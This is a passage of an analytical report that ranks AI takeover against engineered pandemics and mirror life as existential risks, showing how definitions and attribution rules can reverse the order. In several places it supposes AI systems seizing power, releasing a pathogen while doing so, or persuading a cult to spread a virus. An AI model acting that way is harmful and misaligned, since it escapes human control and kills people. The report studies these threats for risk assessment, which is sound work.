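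Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) conclude in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits, but they give two reasons for some doubt about the worst case. First, the immune system is not completely defenceless. Some ordinary bacteria have coats made partly of right-handed amino acids, and mammals can produce antibodies against these, although probably not the full immune response they would need. Second, mirror microbes might already exist undetected, since biologists cannot grow most microbes in the laboratory. If so, the rest of life has been coping with them, though they stress that there is no evidence that such microbes exist.

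RAND has since published a strategy in response to the warning. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that preventive measures must be in place before the first organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They report expert estimates that mirror life could be possible within the next few decades, while Adamala and colleagues thought it was probably at least one decade away. Mirror life therefore matters much more to a forecast for 2100 than to one for the next ten years.

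Probability estimates are scarce. *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone* quotes David Manheim, who began as a sceptic and ended with a "high-single-digit or a very-low-double-digit-probability" of "substantive risk". This figure is not directly comparable to Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, because a substantive risk is not the same as an existential catastrophe. Somebody could be 10% confident that mirror bacteria would be very dangerous if they existed, and still think extinction unlikely because they expect nobody to make them.

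### Whether survivors would rebuild

A mass-death definition is the easiest for a pandemic to meet because it doesn't depend on what the survivors do afterwards. In the 2022 tournament, teams most often estimated that a disease kills more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every three centuries. If that rate continued, the chance of another such disease by 2100 would be above 20%, though most forecasters expected modern medicine to lower that chance. If the threshold is 10% of humanity, no pandemic in the past century has come close to meeting it.

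A strict collapse-based definition requires the damage to last. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "wildfire" scenario in which a pandemic disrupts food, water, power and policing until civilisation breaks down. More people might then die from the breakdown than from the disease. But a pandemic leaves buildings, tools, libraries and seeds intact, and most pathogens would not harm crops, so the survivors would start with far more than the first farmers had.

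They would also have plenty of time to recover. If a population of 800,000 grew by 1% a year, it would return to eight billion in about 930 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 9,200 years. Even that is very short compared with the several billion years ÓhÉigeartaigh expects before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable for animals.

The RAND researchers point out that a small population is far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, which is a reason for more pessimism. Suppose the survivors take ten centuries to recover and face a 1% chance of extinction in each. They would have about a 10% chance of dying out before they recovered, so humanity would keep about 90% of its prospects, and the pandemic would not be an existential catastrophe under either of Greaves's thresholds. The chance of dying out would reach 50% if the risk were about 6.7% per century, which is possible if the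 pathogen keeps returning. Survivors might also fail to recover because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, although the ruins would contain a lot of refined metal. Nobody knows how likely recovery is, because no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed.

### Another intelligent species

If a pandemic killed every human, intelligent life might evolve again. A disease that infected only humans would leave apes, monkeys and many other clever animals alive. Humans evolved within the 66 million years since an asteroid killed off most of the dinosaurs, so there could be time for many more chances. But a species able to build a technological civilisation has appeared only once, as far as anyone knows, and that may have taken a lot of luck. Mirror bacteria would make a second appearance less likely, because they could kill many other species too.

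Bostrom's and Ord's definitions agree in most cases, but they differ if a pandemic kills all humans and a new intelligent species later evolves. That species would be "Earth-originating intelligent life", so if it flourished, Bostrom might not count the pandemic as an existential catastrophe. For Ord, humanity's potential would still be lost, because humans would not have given rise to the new species.

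In Greaves's formula, the possibility of a new species helps AI's ranking. Suppose there is a 30% chance that another species would evolve after our extinction and build a future as good as ours, so that extinction leaves an expected value of 30 out of 100 instead of 0. A pandemic that kills everyone then removes 70. It still counts, because Greaves compares every loss with the loss from extinction, and here the two are equal. An AI takeover that leads to a future worth 30 and prevents any new species from taking over also removes 70. This is more than 63, which is 90% of the loss from extinction, so the takeover counts under the 90% threshold. It did not count when extinction was worth 0, because it then had to remove at least 90.

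If we instead compare each loss with everything humanity had to lose, both events remove 70%, which counts under a 50% threshold but not under a 90% one. Under the 90% threshold, even a pandemic that kills everyone may not be an existential catastrophe, because a new species might arise.

### Disasters that belong on both lists

An AI might release a pathogen while seizing power, and a terrorist might use an AI to design one. Either event could be counted under "AI" or "pandemics", and forecasters seldom specify which. A RAND (2024) assessment for the US government, separate from Vermeer's study, treats AI and severe pandemics, including those from synthetic biology, as different hazards. ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses engineered pathogens under biology, but also lists faster progress in bioscience as one of three ways AI could lead to catastrophe.

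Mirror life could also belong to both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI may help scientists overcome the remaining obstacles to making mirror molecules, although current models predict them poorly because they have little data to learn from.

The ambiguity may already have affected forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the biorisk experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for the total danger from engineered pathogens, but their estimates for particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states or other groups, were fairly similar. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of another route, an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen, and may have assumed that an AI would not count as a "non-state actor". The organisers defined that term as any individual, group or organisation not officially affiliated with a government,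 which leaves it unclear whether an AI qualifies.

Williams also suggests another possible explanation, that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. But if the experts did have AI in mind, part of their estimate for engineered pandemics is actually an estimate for AI takeover.

### How much AI adds to the risk of an epidemic

The most direct evidence on AI-assisted pandemics comes from a 2025 survey, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how their estimates would change if AI gained various abilities, and if governments and companies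 adopted safeguards.

| Situation | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumptions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row were measures to stop users from bypassing an AI model's refusals and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

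Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A high score on a written test may not mean that a model can help someone succeed in a laboratory, so the risk had not necessarily risen to five times the experts' 0.3% estimate.

In a later experiment testing this, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some of which lacked their usual biosecurity safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were about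 the same size, that is four people with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. Their median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. Three months later, 65 of them gave new estimates of the chance of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, thirty left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they were asked to imagine that a future trial found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median rose to 0.7%.

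The second survey does not directly correct the first, because it had a different panel and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The trial tested only novices, and AI might be more useful to someone with laboratory training. The trial is also already dated, since it used models from 2025.

Neither survey measures existential risk. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would have to kill 8,000 times as many to reach a tenth of humanity. The surveys also include accidental releases, which make up an unknown share of the risk. The surveys do suggest that AI could contribute anywhere from almost none to most of the pandemic risk, depending on what the models can do and which safeguards are in place.

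### Three rules for assigning a disaster

We could attribute a disaster to whoever intended the harm, to whatever killed people, or to whatever factor would have prevented the disaster had that factor been different. The table applies these rules to four cases.

| Disaster | Intending agent | Means of death | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI releases a pathogen while seizing power | AI | Pandemics | AI; also pandemics, if better defences against disease would have stopped it |
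| Terrorists design a pathogen with AI's help | Pandemics | Pandemics | Both, if either safer AI or checks on DNA orders would have stopped it |
| A pathogen designed with AI escapes by accident | Neither | Pandemics | Pandemics; also AI, if nobody could have designed it otherwise |
| AI seizes power without killing anyone | AI | Neither | AI |

The first rule fits the definition of AI takeover best, because a takeover depends on who ends up with power, not on which weapons they use. The rule also fits RAND's finding that a pathogen would need an agent with the goal of extinction. Its main weakness is that nobody intends an accident, so accidents need a separate rule, such as assigning them to the technology that escaped. The first rule can also be hard to apply when more than one agent intends the deaths. For example, if an AI persuades a cult to release a virus, investigators might never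 find out about the AI.

Classifying disasters by how people die is much easier, since doctors can identify a disease without knowing who released it. But it almost removes AI from a list of extinction risks. AI has no unique method of killing, so its victims would be counted under pandemics, nuclear war or whatever else it used. The rule also can't classify a takeover in which nobody dies.

The third rule is the most useful for deciding what to fund. In the experts' influenza scenario, AI raises the risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, so it accounts for about 76% of the total. With safeguards, the total is 0.4% and AI accounts for 25%. The true shares may be higher, because the original 0.3% probably includes some help from AI. The same terrorists using the same virus could therefore pose mostly an AI risk in a country without safeguards and mostly a biological risk in a country with them.

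But many disasters have more than one possible remedy. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a 2026 RAND report that proposes nine strategies against AI-enabled biological weapons, and the article gives roles to governments, scientists, public health agencies and technology companies. If either a technology company or a DNA supplier could have stopped an attack, the attack belongs on both lists, and adding the lists would count it twice.

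Forecasters could avoid much of this trouble by giving separate probabilities for pandemics where AI plays no important part, pandemics that people cause with AI's help, and pandemics that AI systems cause while seizing power. Readers could then classify the last two groups by whichever rule suits their purpose.

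## How far a definition must move to reverse the order

Ord's estimate for unaligned AI, 1 in 10, is three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30. If a definition excludes more than two-thirds of the AI risk and none of the pandemic risk, pandemics rank above AI. The break-even points below are this report's own calculations from published estimates, and none of the forecasters has endorsed them.

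The starting figures are old, but Ord has not replaced them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he saw many changes to both risks but no clear overall direction for either. Scientists had developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, but risky research on pathogens continued much as before. AI companies were racing one another, but governments had begun to take an interest. Language models had been trained on enough human writing to learn a great deal about human values, but the problem of getting them to act on those values remained.

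Suppose for now that the chance of an AI takeover is 10% and the chance of an engineered pandemic that permanently ruins humanity's future is 3.3%.

### Extinction and collapse

Let *e* be the share of AI catastrophes that kill everyone, and *b* the share of pandemic catastrophes that do. Under an extinction-only definition, AI's risk is 10% × *e* and the risk from pandemics is 3.3% × *b*, so AI falls behind when

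*e* < *b*/3.

Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research puts *e* at 25%, which gives AI an extinction risk of 2.5%. Pandemics overtake AI only if *b* is above 75%.

That could be true even though it is hard for a disease to reach the last survivors, because *b* is the share of extinctions among pandemics that permanently ruin the future, not the chance that a severe pandemic kills everyone. The other pandemics that ruin the future leave survivors who never rebuild. Suppose that out of 1,000 pandemics that kill most of humanity, 10 kill everyone, and survivors of the other 990 fail to recover 1% of the time. That gives about 10 extinctions and 10 permanent collapses, so *b* is about 50%. If survivors fail to recover only 0.1% of the time, there is about one permanent collapse, and *b* is about 91%.

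But optimism about recovery also lowers the 3.3%, so it does not put pandemics first. If half of the 3.3% is permanent collapse, the chance of extinction is about 1.7%, and removing collapses does not change that. Pandemics come first only for someone who thinks Ord's 3.3% was mostly extinction.

The result is also sensitive to *e*. Greenblatt's later revisions suggest that *e* is about 32%, in which case *b* would have to exceed 96%. If *e* is above a third, no value of *b* is high enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares put *e* far above a third.

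Some estimates already refer to extinction, so they don't need *e*. Evan Hubinger's estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, is high enough to keep AI first whatever the value of *b*. Dario Amodei's 25% is harder to use because it may cover any "catastrophic outcome", although the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes it as a chance of human extinction. If it does cover any such outcome, and a quarter of them kill everyone, the chance of extinction is about 6%, which still puts AI first.

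AI is less likely to rank first under a strict collapse-based definition. This definition counts every pandemic in the 3.3%, because each leads to extinction or to a collapse without recovery, so *b* no longer matters. AI falls behind if fewer than a third of takeovers end advanced civilisation for good. With *e* at 25%, AI ranks second, at 2.5%, unless at least another 8% of takeovers leave survivors but no advanced civilisation. Machines would probably keep industry running in most takeovers with survivors, so Ord's and Greenblatt's estimates together put pandemics first, unless "civilisation" has to be run by humans.

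### How much of the future is lost

We can also rank hazards by expected loss, which is the chance of each catastrophe multiplied by the share of the future's value it destroys. If an AI-run future keeps a share *v* of the value and a pandemic catastrophe loses all of it, AI falls behind when

10% × (1 − *v*) < 3.3%,

or when *v* is above two-thirds.

Few of the people who have estimated *v* put it that high. If *v* is 25%, as Christiano guesses, AI's expected loss is 7.5% of the future, more than twice the expected loss from pandemics. Someone who agrees with Barnett that an AI civilisation might be about as valuable as a human one would rank pandemics first.

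The break-even point rises if another intelligent species could replace humans after a pandemic. With a 30% chance of an equally good replacement, a pandemic that kills everyone loses only 70% of the value, and *v* has to exceed about 77%.

### From 10% to zero

A threshold has a much more abrupt effect. If *v* is 30%, a takeover removes 70% of the value, so AI's risk is 10% with α at 50% and zero with α at 90%. Pandemics that kill everyone count at either threshold, so the order reverses as α passes 70%, even though the predictions about what AI would do stay the same.

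Small differences in *v* can have the same effect. With α at 50%, a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe if it leaves 49% of the value but not if it leaves 51%. Raising *v* from 49% to 51% therefore lowers AI's risk from 10% to zero, but lowers its expected loss only from 5.1% to 4.9%.

Greaves thinks it is good that α is somewhat vague, because the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. This is reasonable for picking out clear cases, but awkward for a ranking in which a small disagreement can move AI from first place to last. She also points out that the same evidence may allow more than one reasonable set of probabilities. The claim that an unaligned AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe could then be true on some sets and false on others. With α at 50%, this happens if the evidence allows any value of *v* from 20% to 60%.

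A definition based on the value actually lost can count some takeovers and exclude others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a guest said that a misaligned AI could have many different goals, some worse than others. Suppose 70% of takeovers lead to a worthless future and 30% to one as good as humanity's own. The average *v* is 30% again, but now seven of AI's ten percentage points count, whether α is 50% or 90%. AI stays first, and would fall behind only if fewer than a third of takeovers were bad enough to count.

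The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose 30% of takeovers leave nothing and 70% leave 60% of the value. A takeover then removes 58% of the value in expectation, so with α at 50%, every takeover counts under the expected-value definition, and AI ranks first. But only the takeovers that leave nothing actually lose more than half of the value, and they account for 3 percentage points of the 10% probability of takeover. Under the definition based on value actually lost, AI therefore ranks just behind pandemics, at 3% against 3.3%.

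### Moving disasters from one list to the other

If an AI kills people with a pathogen while seizing power, a list that sorts disasters by the means of death counts this as a pandemic. Each percentage point moved this way lowers AI's total and raises the pandemic total, so moving a third of AI's risk is enough to make them equal, at 6.7% each. If forecasters instead put these disasters in a separate category, AI's total would fall but the pandemic total would not rise, so two-thirds of AI's risk would have to move. If they counted these disasters under both AI and pandemics, two-thirds of AI's risk would have to be counted in both for the totals to be equal.

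An engineered virus is an obvious weapon for an AI, but a third of takeovers is a larger share than it may seem, because takeovers that kill few people cannot move to the pandemic list. If half of takeovers kill few people, two-thirds of the others would have to rely mainly on a pathogen.

A definition can also move disasters into the AI category. If half of the risk from engineered pandemics comes from people who could not have made the pathogen without AI, and we assign that half to AI, AI's lead over engineered pandemics grows from 3:1 to 7:1. But the larger ratio would describe AI as a technology, and the figure for AI takeover would still be 10%.

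### The same comparison with other forecasts

The 2022 tournament asked directly about extinction, so we can use its figures without *e* or *b*. In Hadshar's figures, the superforecasters considered extinction from AI 38 times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. Their figure for AI is about 26 times lower than Ord's, but their figure for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times lower. For someone who shares their views, AI's lead under an extinction-only definition is much larger than in Ord's list.

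Williams compares several estimates of the risk from pathogens, which the table sets beside the same groups' estimates for AI. The pathogen figures include natural diseases where the source estimated their risk, so the superforecasters' ratio is slightly lower than 38 to 1.

| Source | AI | Pathogens | Ratio | Share of AI's risk that must move to level them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 Oxford participants, extinction | 5% | 2.05% | 2.4 to 1 | 30% |
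| Ord, loss of potential | 10% | 3.3% | 3 to 1 | 33% |
| Tournament specialists, extinction | 3% | 1.01% | 3 to 1 | 33% |
| Metaculus, over 95% dead | 1.9% | 0.17% | 11 to 1 | 46% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.012% | 32 to 1 | 48% |

The specialists' ratio is close to Ord's, but it compares two different groups, one of them very small. The last column never exceeds 50%, because moving half of AI's risk to pandemics gives pandemics at least as much risk as AI keeps. So even someone who shares the superforecasters' views, which put AI far ahead, could reverse the order by assigning disasters differently.

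Ord's 3.3% for pandemics leaves out those from which humanity would recover, so his figures do not give a ranking under a mass-death definition. But if half of takeovers kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, his figure for AI falls to 5%, and pandemics rank first if the chance of one that deadly exceeds 5%. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of killing that many people, but they rated all pathogens together almost as likely as AI to do so. Moving 8% of AI's risk to pathogens would make the two equal.

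Newer forecasts strengthen AI's position. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute took the median forecasts of four leading AI models: 19% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 12.3% for one with AI as the proximate cause. The institute's human experts had given 10% and 5% a few months earlier. Subtracting medians is only a rough guide, but it leaves about 7% for all other causes in the models' forecast and 5% in the experts'. Even if pandemics accounted for all of that, AI would rank first in the models' forecast and tie for first in the experts'.

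One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark by July 2026. This is some reason to take the models seriously, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

### Two changes at once

Some changes cannot be combined because they apply under different definitions. The share of takeovers that kill everyone matters if only extinction counts, while the value of an AI-run future matters if lost value counts. But how disasters are classified and which AI disasters count as takeovers matter under every definition.

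Take *e* at 25% and *b* at 60%. Under an extinction-only definition, AI leads by 2.5% to 2%. Now suppose that a fifth of AI's risk, under any definition, comes from takeovers that kill with a pathogen. Moving that fifth to pandemics does not reverse Ord's original order either, since AI still leads by 8% to 5.3%. But if we make both changes, AI's extinction risk falls to 2% and the pandemics' rises to 2.5%. If *m* is the share that moves, the condition is

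*e*(1 − 2*m*) < *b*/3.

With these values of *e* and *b*, moving anything over a tenth of AI's risk puts pandemics first.

Another pair involves what Ord meant by unaligned AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* says AI could ruin the future by seizing power, making a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, obeying a malicious person, or giving people what they wrongly think they value. The essay tentatively suggests that none of these four matters more than the other three combined. If that is right and Ord's 10% covers all four, takeover accounts for at most five percentage points.

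Five points are still enough to beat pandemics. So is the full ten if *v* is 40%, because the expected loss is then 6%. But if takeover accounts for five points *and* *v* is 40%, its expected loss is only 3%, just below the 3.3% for pandemics. With *s* as the share of AI's risk that comes from takeover, the condition is

*s*(1 − *v*) < 1/3.

The most sudden reversal happens with α at 90%. A takeover that leaves 5% of the value counts as an existential catastrophe, and so does one that leaves no value but gives humans a 6% chance of regaining all their old prospects. A takeover with both features leaves 6% + 94% × 5%, or 10.7%. This is just over the 10% limit, so the takeover no longer counts and AI's risk falls to zero.

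### How far to trust the inputs

These calculations mix estimates that different people made between 2018 and 2025 about slightly different things. Possibly nobody believes all of them.

Greenblatt's 25% applies to takeovers, not to everything in Ord's AI category. If takeovers make up half of that category and the rest never kills everyone, *e* is 12.5% and AI's extinction risk is 1.25%. Pandemics then come first if *b* is above 37.5%. Ord's 10% should already leave out takeovers that keep most of the future's value, so multiplying it by 1 − *v* to calculate expected loss may discount those takeovers twice.

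Rounding alone could explain much of AI's lead. Ord says he usually rounded his estimates to the nearest factor of ten, but 1 in 30, his figure for pandemics, is about halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on that scale. If he chose among 1 in 3, 1 in 10, 1 in 30 and 1 in 100, his unrounded estimates for AI and pandemics could have been almost equal or nearly ten times apart. The hazard ranked first on a list of rough guesses is also more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

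Shendruk objects that figures like Hubinger's are not backed by data. Most of the inputs here aren't either. But the break-even points for *e*, *v* and *m* depend only on the ratio of Ord's AI estimate to his pandemic estimate, so they stay the same even if both estimates are a hundred times too high.

Recent warnings about AI do change the ratio. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nikola Jurkovic, who works at the evaluation group METR, puts the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 at about 50% unless companies deliberately slow down. AI's lead over pandemics, which Ord puts at 3.3%, is then 15 to 1. AI falls behind only if *e* is below *b*/15, *v* is above 93%, or 47% of its risk moves to pandemics. The ratio over equal periods would be even higher, because Ord's figure covers a century,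 but Jurkovic's estimate applies only if there is no slowdown.

A higher chance of takeover does not always raise AI's rank under the expected-value definition, because it also lowers the present prospects against which Greaves measures the loss. If a human-run future is worth 100, an AI-run one is worth 30, and α is 50%, a takeover stops counting as an existential catastrophe once its chance is above about 57%.

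At a 90% chance of takeover, the danger shows up as the possible gain from avoiding it. Present prospects are worth 37, and an event that secured human control for good would raise them by 63. Greaves uses Ord and Cotton-Barratt's term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that adds at least about as much expected value as the future already had.

The table lists the break-even conditions for Ord's figures and, for comparison, the superforecasters' figures. In each row, everything not mentioned stays as it was at the start.

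| Choice | AI falls behind when | What one must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-only | *e* < *b*/3 | If a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, more than 75% of ruinous pandemics do |
| Extinction-only, superforecasters' figures | The 38 to 1 ratio falls below 1 to 1 | They overestimated AI relative to engineered pathogens more than 38-fold |
| Strict collapse-based | Fewer than a third of takeovers end advanced civilisation | Machines usually keep civilisation running after a takeover |
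| Mass-death | A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity is likelier than a takeover that does | If half of takeovers are that deadly, such a pandemic has a chance above 5% |
| Expected loss, no threshold | *v* > 2/3 | AI systems that seize power build a future more than two-thirds as good as ours |
| Expected-value, with a threshold | α ≥ 1 − *v* | If *v* is 30%, only a loss of more than 70%, or a still larger one, should count |
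| Value actually lost | Fewer than a third of takeovers lose more than α | Most takeovers turn out fairly well |
| Disasters sorted by means of death | *m* > 1/3 | More than a third of AI's risk comes from takeovers that kill with a pathogen |
| Takeover separated from other AI risks | *s* < 1/3 | More than two-thirds of Ord's AI figure is human-led lock-in, mistakes or other AI risks |
| Extinction-only, sorted by means of death | *e*(1 − 2*m*) < *b*/3 | If *e* is 25% and *b* is 60%, more than a tenth of AI's risk involves a pathogen |
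| Expected loss, takeover separated | *s*(1 − *v*) < 1/3 | If takeover is half of AI's risk, an AI-run future keeps more than a third of the value |
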